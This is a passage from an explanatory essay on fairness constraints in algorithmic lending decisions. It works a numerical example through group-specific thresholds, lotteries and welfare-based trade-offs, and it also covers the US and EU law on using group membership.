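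Both groups in the example have 100 applicants, so the thresholds move the same distance in opposite directions. At λ = 5 they are 0.8 for A and 0.7 for B. The 30 people in group B with a probability of 0.7 now reach the threshold. Nobody in A has a probability between 0.7 and 0.85, so raising A's threshold changes no decisions, and the lender could equally well leave it at 0.75. The lender now accepts 70 people from each group, and its total falls from 56 to 50.

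We can check this by raising both acceptance rates together, starting from 40%. The next person in A is at 0.85 and adds 0.4, while the next person in B is at 0.7 and subtracts 0.2. Each such pair adds a net 0.2, so the lender should continue until both rates reach 70%. After that, the lender loses money on both members of the pair.

Maximising utility can also lead to levelling down, as the same check shows. If the 30 people in B had been at 0.5 instead of 0.7, each pair would lose 0.6. The lender would then do best to stop at 40%, for a total utility of 44, compared with 26 if it kept all 70 borrowers in A and matched them in B. With these utilities, stopping at 40% becomes the better choice when the next-best people in B fall below 0.65. Requiring that A's acceptance rate not fall would prevent this.

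How far each threshold moves also depends on group size. If A had 900 applicants and B had 100, B's threshold would move nine times as far as A's, because each acceptance in a small group changes that group's rate more. The average of the thresholds, weighted by group size, is always c. Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban (2024), in *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing*, prove that this holds for any number of groups.

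Hardt and colleagues object that demographic parity lets a decision maker accept qualified people in one group and unqualified people in the other, as long as the percentages match. They add that this can happen without bad intent if there is little data on one group. The best rule under demographic parity avoids the problem because it accepts the most promising applicants in each group. But a lender that only has to satisfy demographic parity has no incentive to do so, and an auditor who looks only at acceptance rates wouldn't notice if it didn't.

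### Conditions on people who would repay or default

Equal opportunity compares only the people who would repay. The lender can't tell who they are, but an applicant with probability p adds p to the expected number of them. Let R(A) and R(B) be the expected numbers who would repay, 80.5 and 71 in the example. Accepting someone in A now widens the gap by p/R(A), so the brackets become

in A: p − c − λp/R(A)

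in B: p − c + λp/R(B)

Setting each bracket to zero and solving for p gives a threshold of

c ÷ (1 + m)

where m is λ/R(B) for group B and −λ/R(A) for group A. The price now scales the threshold instead of shifting it, because an applicant who is more likely to repay does more to close the gap.

In group A, 76.4% of the people who would repay get loans. To match that, group B needs loans for 54.2 of its 71 expected repayers, and the original rule gives loans to only 35. Adding the missing 19.2 means lending to about 27.5 more applicants who each have a 0.7 chance of repaying. Each of those loans loses 0.2, so the total falls by about 5.5, to about 50.5. The thresholds are again 0.7 for B, where m is 1/14, and about 0.8 for A.

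Predictive equality compares the people who would default, and an applicant counts towards it in proportion to 1 − p. With F(A) and F(B) for the expected numbers of defaulters, 19.5 and 29, the bracket for A is p − c − λ(1 − p)/F(A), and the threshold is

(c + k) ÷ (1 + k)

where k is λ/F(A) for group A and −λ/F(B) for group B. The lender would accept about 25.5 of the 30 people at 0.7 in B, for a total of about 50.9. The formula is more useful for bail than for lending, where a false positive is a borrower who defaults.

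Zeng and colleagues derive all three rules from one general result. Recent work, such as *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels* (2026), still starts from the first two and estimates them from data.

### Why each group gets a threshold

Corbett-Davies and colleagues proved in 2017, without Lagrange multipliers, that thresholds of this kind are optimal. Their theorem assumes that the probabilities have a positive density everywhere between 0 and 1, so people don't cluster at any single value and no part of the range is empty. Under this assumption, the best policy that satisfies demographic parity accepts everyone above a threshold that depends only on the group. The best policy that satisfies predictive equality has the same form but different thresholds. Both policies are unique, apart from differences that affect a negligible share of people.

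The theorem also covers conditional statistical parity, a weaker condition that requires equal rates only among people who match on a factor the decision maker considers legitimate, such as the number of previous convictions. The thresholds then depend on both the group and that factor.

Under demographic parity, the lender does best at any common acceptance rate by taking the most promising applicants in each group until it reaches that rate, so the best rule sets a threshold for each group. As the rate rises, each additional borrower from a group is less promising than the last, so the lender's total utility has a single peak. Because the acceptance rate is the same in every group, a lender can convert each score into a percentile within the applicant's own group and apply one cutoff to the percentiles.

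For predictive equality, Corbett-Davies and colleagues start from a policy that doesn't use thresholds and improve it. Suppose a lender accepts 10 people with a 0.7 chance of repaying and refuses 30 people in the same group with a 0.9 chance. If it accepts the 30 and refuses the 10 instead, it still expects three defaults, so the false positive rate doesn't change. But expected repayments rise from 7 to 27, and the value of the loans rises from −2 to 18. Any policy that accepts worse applicants over better ones in the same group can be improved by such a swap, so the best policy must use a threshold within each group.

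The mirror-image argument works for equal opportunity. Nine loans with a 0.7 chance of repayment and seven with a 0.9 chance both produce 6.3 expected repayments, but the nine produce 2.7 expected defaults and the seven only 0.7. Replacing the nine with the seven leaves the approval rate among repayers unchanged and raises the value from −1.8 to 4.2.

Zeng and colleagues trace these results to the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which statisticians have used since 1933 to design tests that detect as many real effects as possible for a given rate of false alarms. The lender likewise maximises one sum while holding another fixed, so it should compare how much each applicant adds to the first sum with how much they add to the second.

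Thresholds also remain optimal if the lender only has to bring the gap below some limit. In the example, a lender that tolerates a gap of 10 percentage points in acceptance rates would accept 20 of the 30 people at 0.7 in B, for a total of 52. Zeng and colleagues prove that closing each further point loses at least as much utility as closing the one before, so closing the last few points may lose much more than closing the first few.

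### Lotteries at the threshold

The invented applicants violate the continuity assumption because they fall into four bands. This happens to cause no trouble for demographic parity, which requires lending to all 30 of the people in B at 0.7. Equal opportunity requires lending to 27.5 of them, so that 76.4% of B's repayers get loans. No threshold achieves that rate, because a threshold of 0.7 gives loans to 78.9% of B's repayers and one just above 0.7 gives loans to 49.3%.

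The solution is a lottery among the 30 people exactly at the threshold in B, each of whom gets a loan with probability 0.916. Everyone in B above the threshold gets a loan, and everyone below it gets none. The people at the threshold are those whose bracket in the Lagrangian derivation is zero, so the lender is indifferent about them at the given multiplier and can accept as many as the constraint requires. *Fair Classification via Unconstrained Optimization* (2020) contains a general theorem that the optimal rule is a threshold in each group, with randomisation only at the threshold. Zeng and colleagues prove a similar result for scores of any distribution.

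With a continuous score, a lender can meet the equal opportunity condition by moving a threshold slightly, without a lottery. Corbett-Davies and colleagues regard their continuity assumption as weak, because anyone can satisfy it by smoothing the scores a tiny amount. But when a score has only a few values, smoothing amounts to a lottery. COMPAS, for example, gives each defendant a whole number from 1 to 10. Adding a small random number to each score would remove the ties, but chance would then decide between defendants who both scored 5.

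A lender that dislikes lotteries could instead collect more information about the 30 applicants, who may differ more than their scores do. It could also accept them all, which would reduce utility by only another 0.5 and leave a difference of 2.5 points in group B's favour. That policy satisfies demographic parity exactly and comes close to equal opportunity. Diamond's argument for fair chances supports holding a draw, at least within group B.

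Equalized odds, which combines equal opportunity with predictive equality, needs two Lagrange multipliers and usually more randomness. In the example, the lender would use a lottery in each group, accepting about 24 of the 30 people at 0.85 in A and about 21 of the 30 at 0.7 in B. In both groups, 69.9% of those who would repay and 38.8% of those who would default would get loans. The total of 49.4 is the lowest in the table, and about six good applicants in A are denied loans they would get under every other condition.

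| Condition | Threshold in each group | Accepted in A | Accepted in B | Lender's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | c | 70 | 40 | 56 |
| Demographic parity | c minus a constant | 70 | 70 | 50 |
| Equal opportunity | c ÷ (1 + m) | 70 | 67.5 | 50.5 |
| Predictive equality | (c + k) ÷ (1 + k) | 70 | 65.5 | 50.9 |
| Equalized odds | Both corrections at once | 63.8 | 60.9 | 49.4 |

Hardt and colleagues explain why equalized odds is demanding. For each group, a lender can plot the share of repayers who get loans against the share of defaulters who do, at every possible threshold. Equalized odds requires both groups to be at the same point on this plot. If the two curves never cross, the lender has to deliberately make worse decisions than it could for the better-predicted group. *Equalised Odds is not Equal Individual Odds* (2023) describes how the lender does this by setting two thresholds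 in that group and deciding by chance about everyone whose score lies between them. An applicant can then be refused a loan while someone with a lower score gets one.

### When the best applicants are refused

All the conditions so far compare how often people get loans. Another popular condition, *predictive parity* or equal positive predictive value, requires the same share of accepted borrowers to repay in each group. Northpointe, the company that developed COMPAS, defended its tool by this standard. The condition is also practical for lenders, because they observe repayment only among the people they accept, and it requires no other repayment data.

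In the example, the original rule almost satisfies predictive parity. The lender can expect 87.9% of its borrowers in A and 87.5% of those in B to repay. Accepting one or two of the 20 people at 0.7 in A removes the difference with the smallest loss to the total. The total falls by only about 0.3, and the extra loans go to the group that already gets more.

*Enforcing Group Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (Baumann, Hannák and Heitz, 2022) shows that the best policy under predictive parity may accept a group's weaker applicants and refuse its strongest. Suppose the lender serves group B and a small group C, which has seven applicants with a 0.95 chance of repaying and three with a 0.85 chance. Without a constraint, the lender would accept all ten people in C, of whom 92% should repay, compared with 87.5% in B. It can't raise B's rate to 92%, because even B's best applicants have only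 a 0.9 chance of repaying, so it has to lower C's.

Everyone in C already has a loan, so lowering C's threshold doesn't help, and the lender can reduce the average only by refusing good borrowers. The lender does best by accepting all three people at 0.85 and just one of the seven at 0.95, for an average of 87.5%. Six of the best applicants in either group lose their loans, and the total falls from 26.8 to 22.

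The algebra shows where the ranking turns over. Fix a target repayment rate v that the accepted borrowers in each group must meet on average, so that the sum of d × (p − v) is zero. With a price μ on this condition, an applicant's bracket is

p − c − μ(p − v) = (1 − μ)p − (c − μv)

If μ is below 1, the bracket rises with p, and the result is an ordinary threshold. If μ is above 1, as in group C, where it is about 2.7, the bracket falls with p, so the lender accepts people *below* a cutoff. Baumann and colleagues' theorem gives a simple test for which people to drop. If the target is higher than the average probability in the whole group, the lender should drop people from the bottom, and if it is lower, from the top. This is because, once the target is fixed, the lender's profit depends only on how many loans it makes, so it wants to make as many as possible.

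Baumann and colleagues also simulated a lender that earns 7 from a repaid loan and loses 3 on a default. When the two groups were equal in size, the best policy used ordinary thresholds, with a higher one for the disadvantaged group. When they shrank the better-off group to a tenth of the other's size and changed nothing else, the best policy was to refuse the better-off group's most reliable applicants. Refusing these few applicants cost the lender less than changing decisions about the larger group.

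Zeng, Dobriban and Cheng (2022), in *Fair Bayes-Optimal Classifiers Under Predictive Parity*, found the same exception and a condition that rules it out. Ordinary thresholds remain optimal if, in every group, the people above c repay at a rate at least as high as the average rate of any whole group. Groups A and B meet this condition, since their members above c repay at a rate of at least 87.5%, which exceeds A's average of 80.5%, but groups B and C do not. They expect the condition to hold in many lending and hiring problems, where the break-even probability is high or good candidates are rare. Where it fails, they recommend a different measure of fairness.

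If the lender may not pass over a better applicant for a worse one in the same group, predictive parity is impossible between groups B and C, because C's borrowers would repay at 92% or more and B's at 90% at most. *Sufficiency*, a stricter version of predictive parity, also requires equal repayment rates among the people refused. Baumann and colleagues prove that in every group but one, the best policy under sufficiency treats some people unfairly relative to others in the same group. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) cites cases in which constraints meant to promote fairness make some subgroups significantly worse off, and questions whether such constraints are appropriate.

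### A limit on the number of loans

The lender has so far had enough money for every loan it wanted to make. Suppose it can make only 100. Without a fairness condition, it would accept the 60 people at 0.9 and 40 of the 50 at 0.85. If it drew lots among the 50, it would expect to accept 64 people in A and 36 in B. Its total expected utility would be 52.

Demographic parity now means 50 loans for each group. In A, the lender accepts the 40 people at 0.9 and 10 of the 30 at 0.85. In B, it accepts the 40 people at 0.85 or above and 10 of the 30 at 0.7. The total is 46. The lender loses 6, just as it did without the limit, but with only 100 loans, B's extra loans leave fewer for A. On average, 14 fewer people in A get loans, all of whom would have been profitable borrowers.

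A limit therefore weakens one of the easier defences of demographic parity, because the lender can no longer promise to help group B without making anyone in group A worse off. The lender has to defend a transfer from one group to the other, although this isn't levelling down, since people in B gain.

Formally, a limit on the number of loans adds a second price, which applies to every loan and so raises c. In the example, the thresholds under demographic parity are 0.85 and 0.7. They average 0.775, so the lender acts as if its break-even probability had risen from 0.75 to 0.775. Corbett-Davies and colleagues prove that each number of acceptances has a matching value of c, so thresholds remain optimal under a limit. They use this result in their study of Broward County, Florida, where they fix the share of defendants detained.

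Baumann and colleagues show that under predictive parity, by contrast, every policy that meets the lender's chosen number of loans and target repayment rate has the same utility. The lender could therefore give nearly all the loans to one group without losing utility or violating predictive parity.

### Whether the rule may depend on the group

Every rule in the table except the first treats two people with the same probability differently because of their group. A US lender that openly did this by race or sex would probably break the law. According to *Operationalizing Fairness* (Singh, Kalita and Singh, 2026), group-specific thresholds count as disparate treatment under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. For hiring, the paper cites section 106 of the Civil Rights Act of 1991, which prohibits different cutoff scores based on race or sex. A recruiter therefore can't lower the pass mark for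 one group, even to remedy past exclusion.

The Act makes an exception for *special purpose credit programmes*, through which a lender can offer credit to an economically disadvantaged class of people. A bank might have used one to justify lending to the 30 people at 0.7 in group B. But the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the agency that writes the detailed rules, restricted these programmes in a rule that took effect on 21 July 2026. According to *CFPB Finalizes Rule Narrowing Fair Lending Regulations*, a summary by the law firm Steptoe, the rule prohibits or restricts programmes that target customers by characteristics such as race, sex or religion. The National Consumer Law Center, which opposes the rule, concludes in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* that for-profit lenders have practically lost the ability to offer such programmes. Volkova (2026) reported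 in *Federal agencies reverse Biden-era credit guidance* that in August seven federal agencies also withdrew guidance from 2022 that had encouraged such programmes.

The same rule reduces the legal pressure on a lender to depart from a single threshold. Under the doctrine of *disparate impact*, a neutral practice can be unlawful if it disadvantages one group more than another. A single threshold does this when it accepts 70% of A and 40% of B. Orrick's *CFPB finalizes amendments to Regulation B, eliminating disparate-impact liability provisions* (2026) notes that the CFPB removed the provisions supporting such claims, although most of the roughly 64,500 comments opposed the rule. Berry's *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (2026) reports that the Federal Trade Commission stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims in August.

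These rules may change again. On 29 October 2026, the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community development corporations sued the Bureau in federal court in Massachusetts. The suit challenges the removal or narrowing of three long-standing protections (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). If the plaintiffs win, for-profit lenders could again use group membership through special purpose programmes.

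European Union law also prohibits direct discrimination but leaves more room for exceptions. Directives from 2000 on race and 2004 on sex apply to services such as loans, and both allow member states to adopt measures that compensate for disadvantages linked to those traits. Because the directives give this permission to member states, a bank would probably need support in national law to set different thresholds by race or sex. EU law also covers indirect discrimination, so a lender may have to justify a single threshold that excludes far more people in one group.

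In hiring cases, the EU's Court of Justice has made a distinction similar to the one between breaking a tie and lowering a threshold. In *Marschall* (1997), it allowed an employer to prefer a woman over an equally qualified man where women were under-represented, provided that the employer considered each man's individual circumstances. In *Abrahamsson* (2000), it rejected a rule that preferred less qualified candidates of the under-represented sex. If a recruiter with a fixed number of jobs lowered the threshold for women, they would sometimes choose a less qualified woman over a more qualified man, which is closer to *Abrahamsson*.

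### What one threshold can still achieve

A lender that must use the same threshold for both groups can still narrow the gap by lowering that threshold. At 0.7, it accepts 90 people in A and 70 in B. The gap in acceptance rates shrinks from 30 points to 20, and the gap among people who would repay shrinks from 27 points to 15. But the total falls by 10, to 46, because the lender also accepts the 20 people at 0.7 in A. Group-specific thresholds closed the whole gap in acceptance rates and lowered the total by only 6. The lender can close that gap completely with one threshold only if it accepts everybody, which gives a total of 6, or nobody.

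Zeng and colleagues work out the best rule for a decision maker who can use group membership when designing the rule but not when applying it. The threshold then depends on how likely the applicant's other characteristics make it that they belong to each group. For two groups of equal size, it is

c + s × (2q − 1)

where q is the probability that the applicant is in A and s is a constant that sets the strength of the correction. If s is 0.1, someone with a postcode and work history typical of A, with q = 0.9, faces a threshold of 0.83. Someone with q = 0.1 faces 0.67.

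This rule does not use an applicant's race, but its designer chose it to favour people who probably belong to B. A court probably would not accept that. The rule also targets B less accurately than a rule that uses group membership directly. For example, a member of B who lives in a mostly A neighbourhood faces the higher threshold, even though the policy is meant to help her.

Singh and colleagues keep one threshold and add fairness to the objective. They search for the threshold that minimises a weighted sum of missed cases, false alarms and the gap between groups in the share of true cases found, then raise it if the number of acceptances would exceed a fixed limit. This limit determined the final threshold in more than 80% of the settings they tried. The weight on fairness usually made no difference in those settings, since a lender without money for more loans can't lower its threshold.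 Fairness could then change the result only by making the threshold stricter.

Better information can narrow the gaps between groups and also raise the lender's total. Suppose the lender finds new data, such as a record of rent payments, that splits the people at 0.7 in each group into equal halves, one at 0.9 and the other at 0.5. With the threshold still at 0.75, it would accept 10 more people in A and 15 more in B. The gap in acceptance rates would narrow from 30 points to 25, and the gap among people who would repay from 27 points to 19. The lender's total would rise from 56 to 71, before the cost of collecting the data. Requiring equal opportunity makes the lender bear the losses from its own poor predictions, which gives it a reason to improve them. Hardt and colleagues count this as an advantage of the condition.

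## Weighing the welfare of the people decided about

The fairness conditions so far compare how often people in each group get loans or repay them, but leave out how a loan affects the borrower. Someone who borrows and defaults may end up worse off than if the lender had refused her, yet under demographic parity her loan counts as much as anyone else's. A lender can avoid this by defining a separate utility function for applicants and judging each policy partly by how that utility is distributed between the two groups.

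### What a loan is worth to an applicant

*A Justice-Based Framework for the Analysis of Algorithmic Fairness-Utility Trade-Offs* (Hertweck, Baumann and colleagues, 2022) gives example values that a bank might agree on with representatives of its applicants. An applicant who borrows and repays gains 10, and one who borrows and defaults loses 5. An applicant who would have repaid loses 1 if the bank refuses her, because she must spend time applying elsewhere. An applicant who would have defaulted neither gains nor loses if refused.

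For an applicant with probability p of repaying, the expected value of a loan is 10p − 5(1 − p) and that of a refusal is −p. The loan is better for her by 16p − 5, which is positive when p is above 0.3125. The 90 applicants with repayment probabilities of 0.7 and 0.5 are between this figure and the lender's break-even point, so they would benefit on average from loans that the lender would rather not make.

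These values depend on facts that could be different. The loss of 1 is based on the assumption that another bank will lend, which is optimistic if every bank uses the same model. If a default harmed the borrower by 15 instead of 5, the loan would be worthwhile for her only if her probability of repaying were at least about 0.58, and lending to people at 0.5 would harm them on average.

Baumann, Hertweck and colleagues (2022), in *Distributive Justice as the Foundational Premise of Fair ML*, invent a medical case in which equal acceptance rates do this kind of harm. A drug cures a cancer but gives some patients severe side effects. Over one year, a patient loses the equivalent of 0.4 years of healthy life if the cancer is untreated, and 0.8 if the drug causes side effects. The drug helps only patients whose chance of avoiding side effects is above 0.5, and the hospital treats exactly those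 patients. Side effects are more common in a minority group, so the hospital treats a smaller share of its members. To equalise the rates, it would have to treat minority patients who are better off without the drug, or withhold the drug from majority patients who would benefit. For example, a patient with a 0.4 chance of avoiding side effects would expect to lose 0.48 years with the drug and 0.4 without it.

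### The lender, the applicants and a planner

Gupta and colleagues build a general framework from utilities like these. They give the decision maker one utility function and the decision subjects another, and average the subjects' utility within each group. A *social planner*, such as a regulator, then turns the group averages into a single measure of fairness. An egalitarian planner wants the smallest possible gap between the averages. A planner concerned with the worst-off group wants the lower average to be as high as possible, an idea that Gupta and colleagues adapt from Rawls.

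Gupta and colleagues keep the decision maker's aim and the planner's aim separate. A policy is on the *Pareto frontier* if no available policy does better on one aim without doing worse on the other. They want everyone involved to look at the frontier before choosing a policy, instead of fixing a fairness constraint in advance and learning later what they gave up by doing so.

Applying Hertweck and colleagues' values to the 200 applicants gives these results:

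| Policy | Lender's total | Average utility in A | Average utility in B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lender's best rule | 56 | 5.54 | 2.89 | 2.65 |
| Also accept everyone at 0.7 in B | 50 | 5.54 | 4.75 | 0.79 |
| Then refuse about 9 people at 0.85 in A | 46.3 | 4.75 | 4.75 | 0 |
| Or accept about 26 people at 0.5 in B | 23.8 | 5.54 | 5.54 | 0 |

Accepting everyone at 0.7 in B achieves demographic parity, but group A remains ahead because its borrowers are more likely to repay and so benefit more from their loans. The way to close the rest of the gap that harms the lender least is to level down by refusing good applicants in A. An egalitarian planner would accept this, since the alternative way to close the gap leaves the lender much worse off. A planner concerned with the worst-off group would reject it, because group B is no better off and the lender is 3.7 worse off. Whether levelling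 down appears on the frontier therefore depends on whether fairness is measured by the gap between the groups or by the welfare of the worst-off group.

Both planners consider only the average welfare of each group, not how welfare is distributed within it. About 13 of the 26 people at 0.5 would default and lose 5 each, but the average for B still rises because the other 13 gain 10 each. Someone who cares about the worst-off individuals rather than the worst-off group may not count this as an improvement.

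### Parity conditions as special cases

If a loan is worth 1 to the applicant and a refusal 0, whether or not the applicant repays, then a group's average utility is its acceptance rate. A planner who requires average utility to be equal across groups is therefore requiring demographic parity. Baumann and colleagues prove that any two different values for a loan and a refusal lead to the same condition, as long as the values don't depend on repayment and are the same in both groups.

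Equal opportunity results from comparing only the people who would repay. With the values of 10 and −1, a group's average among these people is

−1 + 11 × (share of them who get loans)

Under the lender's best rule, the average is 7.40 in A and 4.42 in B. The averages are equal only if the shares are equal. The loss of 5 on a default doesn't affect them, because nobody in the comparison defaults.

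A lender that adopts equal opportunity on these grounds assumes that only people who would repay have a claim to benefit, that a loan is worth the same to all of them, and that equality matters more than how well each group does. Baumann and colleagues think all three assumptions are disputable. They also show that predictive parity amounts to comparing only the people who got loans. This helps explain how a policy can satisfy predictive parity by refusing a group's best applicants, since the comparison then leaves out those applicants' losses.

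### How much the lender keeps

Gupta and colleagues tested their framework on the German credit dataset, which covers 1,000 applications, and compared men and women. They used Hertweck and colleagues' values for applicants. Under the worst-off measure, the bank could keep about 98% of its maximum utility with separate rules for men and women. Under the egalitarian measure, closing the gap completely left the bank with less than 75%. With one rule for both sexes, the bank couldn't get close to a zero gap without a substantial loss.

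The two percentages are hard to compare because the worst-off measure has no natural stopping point, whereas a gap of zero is a fixed target. The share of its maximum that the lender keeps therefore depends on how far it raises the worst-off measure. In the example, the lender keeps 89% if it raises group B's average to 4.75, and 43% if it raises it to 5.54. B gets most of the benefit by 4.75, which is a good reason to stop there.

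The bank's losses matter too. In Gupta and colleagues' model, a default costs the bank only 1% of the loan. Hertweck and colleagues used the same dataset but assumed that the bank loses the whole loan if a borrower defaults and earns 10% interest if the borrower repays, so it breaks even when the chance of repayment is about 91%. They measured fairness by the average utility of the worse-off sex, counting only people who would repay. Most policies on their frontier lost the bank money, but a few profitable ones still gave both sexes high utility, and Hertweck and colleagues suggest that the two sides might agree on one of these. They offer no theory of how to choose a point on the frontier, and say that the choice reflects how much the people involved care about fairness and about the bank's profit.

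Gupta and colleagues also took the policies with the best trade-offs between accuracy and equal opportunity and measured their utilities. These policies covered only a small part of the possible trade-offs in utility, and often not the best part. A bank that compares only accuracy and approval rates may therefore miss policies that serve both sides better.

### When randomising helps

Randomising can't raise the lender's own total, but it can reduce the gap between groups. Suppose a generous policy accepts everyone at 0.85 or above in A and everyone at 0.7 or above in B. A strict policy treats B the same way but refuses the 30 people at 0.85 in A.

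| Policy | Lender's total | Average in A | Average in B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generous | 50 | 5.54 | 4.75 | A ahead by 0.79 |
| Strict | 38 | 2.96 | 4.75 | B ahead by 1.80 |
| Generous with probability 0.7, otherwise strict | 46.3 | 4.75 | 4.75 | 0 |

The lender's total and each group's average under the mixture are weighted averages of their values under the two policies. The mixture's gap is smaller than the weighted average of the two gap sizes, which is about 1.1, because the two gaps run in opposite directions and cancel. On a graph of the lender's total against the gap, the mixture lies below the straight line that joins the two policies.

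The worst-off measure is also higher than a weighted average here, at 4.75 under the mixture compared with about 4.2. That doesn't help the lender, because the generous policy alone reaches 4.75 and brings in more money.

If the lender makes one random draw to choose a policy for everybody, the groups are equal only in expectation, and whichever policy it picks leaves a gap between them. If it draws separately for each of the 30 people at 0.85 in A, it refuses about nine of them each time and the gap stays small.

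Gupta and colleagues prove that randomised policies improve the frontier exactly when the frontier of deterministic policies curves inward somewhere, so that mixing two policies does better than the deterministic policies between them. Under the egalitarian measure, this happens when the decision maker gains much more from a good acceptance than it loses from a bad one. Under the worst-off measure, the decision maker's interests must also conflict with those of at least one group. To test for conflict, they multiply the two sides' utilities for each combination of decision and outcome and add the products, with a negative sum indicating conflict. For the lender and its applicants, the sum is 1 × 10 + (−3) × (−5) = 25, so their interests are broadly aligned.

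The lender also loses more on a default than it gains on a repayment, so it meets neither condition. Because the applicants fall into bands, no threshold in A closes the gap exactly, which is the only reason the mixture helped.

A lender that loses only 0.1 on a default wants to lend to all 200 people, which gives an average of 7.08 in A and 5.65 in B. Everyone in B is already accepted, so the lender can close the gap only by refusing people in A. With a threshold rule, it refuses the weakest applicants first and has to refuse about 28 of them, losing 16.7. If it instead refuses everyone in A with the same probability, 18%, it loses only 14.2. The lottery needs fewer refusals because it turns away some of the strongest applicants, who have the most to lose. Randomising can therefore improve the egalitarian measure by levelling down, making people in A worse off without helping anyone in B.

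Gupta and colleagues tested rules in which the chance of acceptance rises smoothly with the score. One rule, centred on 0.75, would accept 82% of people who score 0.9, 38% of those who score 0.7 and 8% of those who score 0.5. In five datasets on credit, hiring and intensive care, they measured the area of trade-offs that each kind of policy made available, on a scale from 0 to 1. Randomising usually enlarged this area under the egalitarian measure but changed it little under the worst-off measure.

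The German results depended on whether the bank could treat men and women differently. With one rule for both sexes, randomising raised the area from 0.18 to 0.35 among the applicants used to select the policies, but only from 0.29 to 0.31 among new applicants. With separate rules, it raised the area from 0.63 to 0.96 among new applicants. A lender legally required to use one rule can expect less benefit from randomising than the rise from 0.18 to 0.35 suggests.

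### Asking people what they would trade

Gupta and colleagues leave the final choice to negotiation. In *Learning to Be Fair*, Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2021) propose first asking people how they would trade better outcomes against equity, then computing the policy that fits their answers. Their example is a public defender's office in Santa Clara County, California, which could offer clients free rides to court. Clients who miss a court date may face arrest and weeks in jail.

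The obvious policy is to give rides to the people whose chance of appearing in court would rise most per dollar. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues simulated this policy with records of 22,283 cases, assuming that rides cost $5 a mile and that everyone given a ride appears. With a budget of $80,000, the office would spend an average of $7.40 per white client and $5.38 per Vietnamese client, because Vietnamese clients tend to live farther from the courthouse.

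Their objective subtracts a penalty for such differences:

value of the outcomes − λ × (difference between a group's average spending and the overall average), summed over groups

The value of the outcomes can include the clients' welfare. One version counts a ride as a benefit even to someone who would have got to court anyway, and gives extra weight to clients who often encounter the police, since an arrest warrant is more likely to put them in jail.

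The penalty λ works like the Lagrange multiplier that enforced demographic parity, except that it now measures how much people are willing to give up to make the gap smaller. Some gap may therefore remain.

Chohlas-Wood and colleagues find the best policy by solving a *linear programme*, which maximises a weighted sum subject to limits that are also weighted sums. The unknowns are the probabilities of giving each type of client a ride, and the budget is one of the limits. The size of a group's difference from the average isn't a weighted sum, because it is positive whether the group is above or below the average. They therefore add an unknown w for each group and require the difference to lie between −w and w. Subtracting λw from the objective pushes w down until it equals the size of the difference. An ordinary computer takes a second or two to solve a problem with 1,000 types of people,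 ten groups and five possible actions. They prove that the problem is NP-hard with arbitrary utility functions, so there is probably no fast general method.

The same method applies to loans. Each loan at 0.7 in group B costs the lender 0.2 and narrows the gap in acceptance rates by one percentage point. The programme lends to all 30 if people would give up more than 0.2 per point, and to none if they would give up less. No value of λ makes lending to 15 the only best policy. Penalties proportional to the gap have this weakness, although it matters less when scores vary more, because each further loan then costs more than the one before. A squared penalty would also allow compromises but is harder to compute.

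Chohlas-Wood and colleagues asked 136 Americans to choose a policy for an invented county where half the residents are Black, half are white, and Black residents live farther from the court. Most accepted fewer court appearances overall so that more Black clients would get rides. Democrats and Republicans both gave Black clients about half the rides on average, but people within each party disagreed widely. The survey is strong evidence against assuming that everybody wants the highest number of appearances. It doesn't settle whose λ the office should use, and the respondents were members of the public, not clients who need rides.

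The survey asked about numbers of rides, but the penalty in the Santa Clara example applies to spending. This difference matters because equal spending buys fewer rides for people who live farther away. A planner who wants to help clients equally might therefore have to spend more on Vietnamese clients than on white ones.

### Lotteries for scarce places

In a linear programme, chance is a way to reach the best total. *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* (Jain, Creel and Wilson, 2024) argues that fairness itself often requires chance when there are more deserving people than jobs, kidneys or training places. The paper draws on Broome's view that a weighted lottery respects claims that the decision maker can't satisfy. It also argues that machine learning predictions underestimate some people's claims because they rest on incomplete data about similar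 people, and that a fixed cutoff makes refusal certain for the people affected.

The harm grows when many organisations use similar models. Jain and colleagues report that more than 60% of Fortune 100 companies use the same supplier of hiring tools, so one mistaken score could shut a candidate out of many jobs. An early refusal can also hurt a person's later chances, for example when a patient who was refused one treatment then looks like a worse candidate for the next treatment.

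They recommend a partial lottery, in which the strongest candidates are guaranteed places and people near the cutoff enter a draw for the rest. They tested it on Swiss data about unemployed people, with places for a quarter of them on support programmes meant for those who would otherwise stay unemployed for at least a year. Choosing the people with the highest predicted risk was right 63.3% of the time. Giving half the places to the people at highest risk and the other half by lottery to people near the cutoff lowered that rate by only 0.8%.

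A small fall in the success rate can be expensive for a lender. Suppose the lender can make only 100 loans. It accepts the 60 people with a 0.9 probability of repaying and holds a lottery for the remaining 40 loans among the 100 people at 0.85 and 0.7, weighted by that probability. People at 0.85 then have about a 43% chance of a loan and people at 0.7 about 37%. Expected repayments fall only from 88 to 85, but the lender's total falls from 52 to about 41, because each default costs three times what a repayment earns.

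The benefit to applicants depends on how many lenders there are. If three such banks draw independently, someone at 0.7 who applies to all of them has a 25% chance of being refused by all three, which was certain before the lottery. For someone at 0.85, that chance rises from under 1% to about 19%. The lottery spreads exclusion more evenly, but applicants with better prospects bear part of the harm.

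### Unequal need, and what to tell the losers

The philosopher Brad Hooker objected to Broome that a weighted lottery can produce very unfair results when needs differ greatly. If one person will die without a medicine and another will lose a finger, the second person may win the draw. Jain and colleagues agree that this would be unfair, and partly for that reason they prefer a partial lottery, which keeps very strong and very weak claims out of the draw. This answers Hooker's case, but the decision maker still has to judge who is close enough to the cutoff to take part. Jain and colleagues also rule out lotteries in criminal justice, because each defendant has a right to a decision on the facts of the case and isn't competing with other defendants.

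Even equal need may not require a lottery. *From Choice to Chance?* considers two castaways and a lifeboat that can reach only one of them, and questions the common view that the rescuer must give them equal chances. If a rescuer may simply pick one, a lender needs a further reason to prefer a lottery, such as preventing favouritism.

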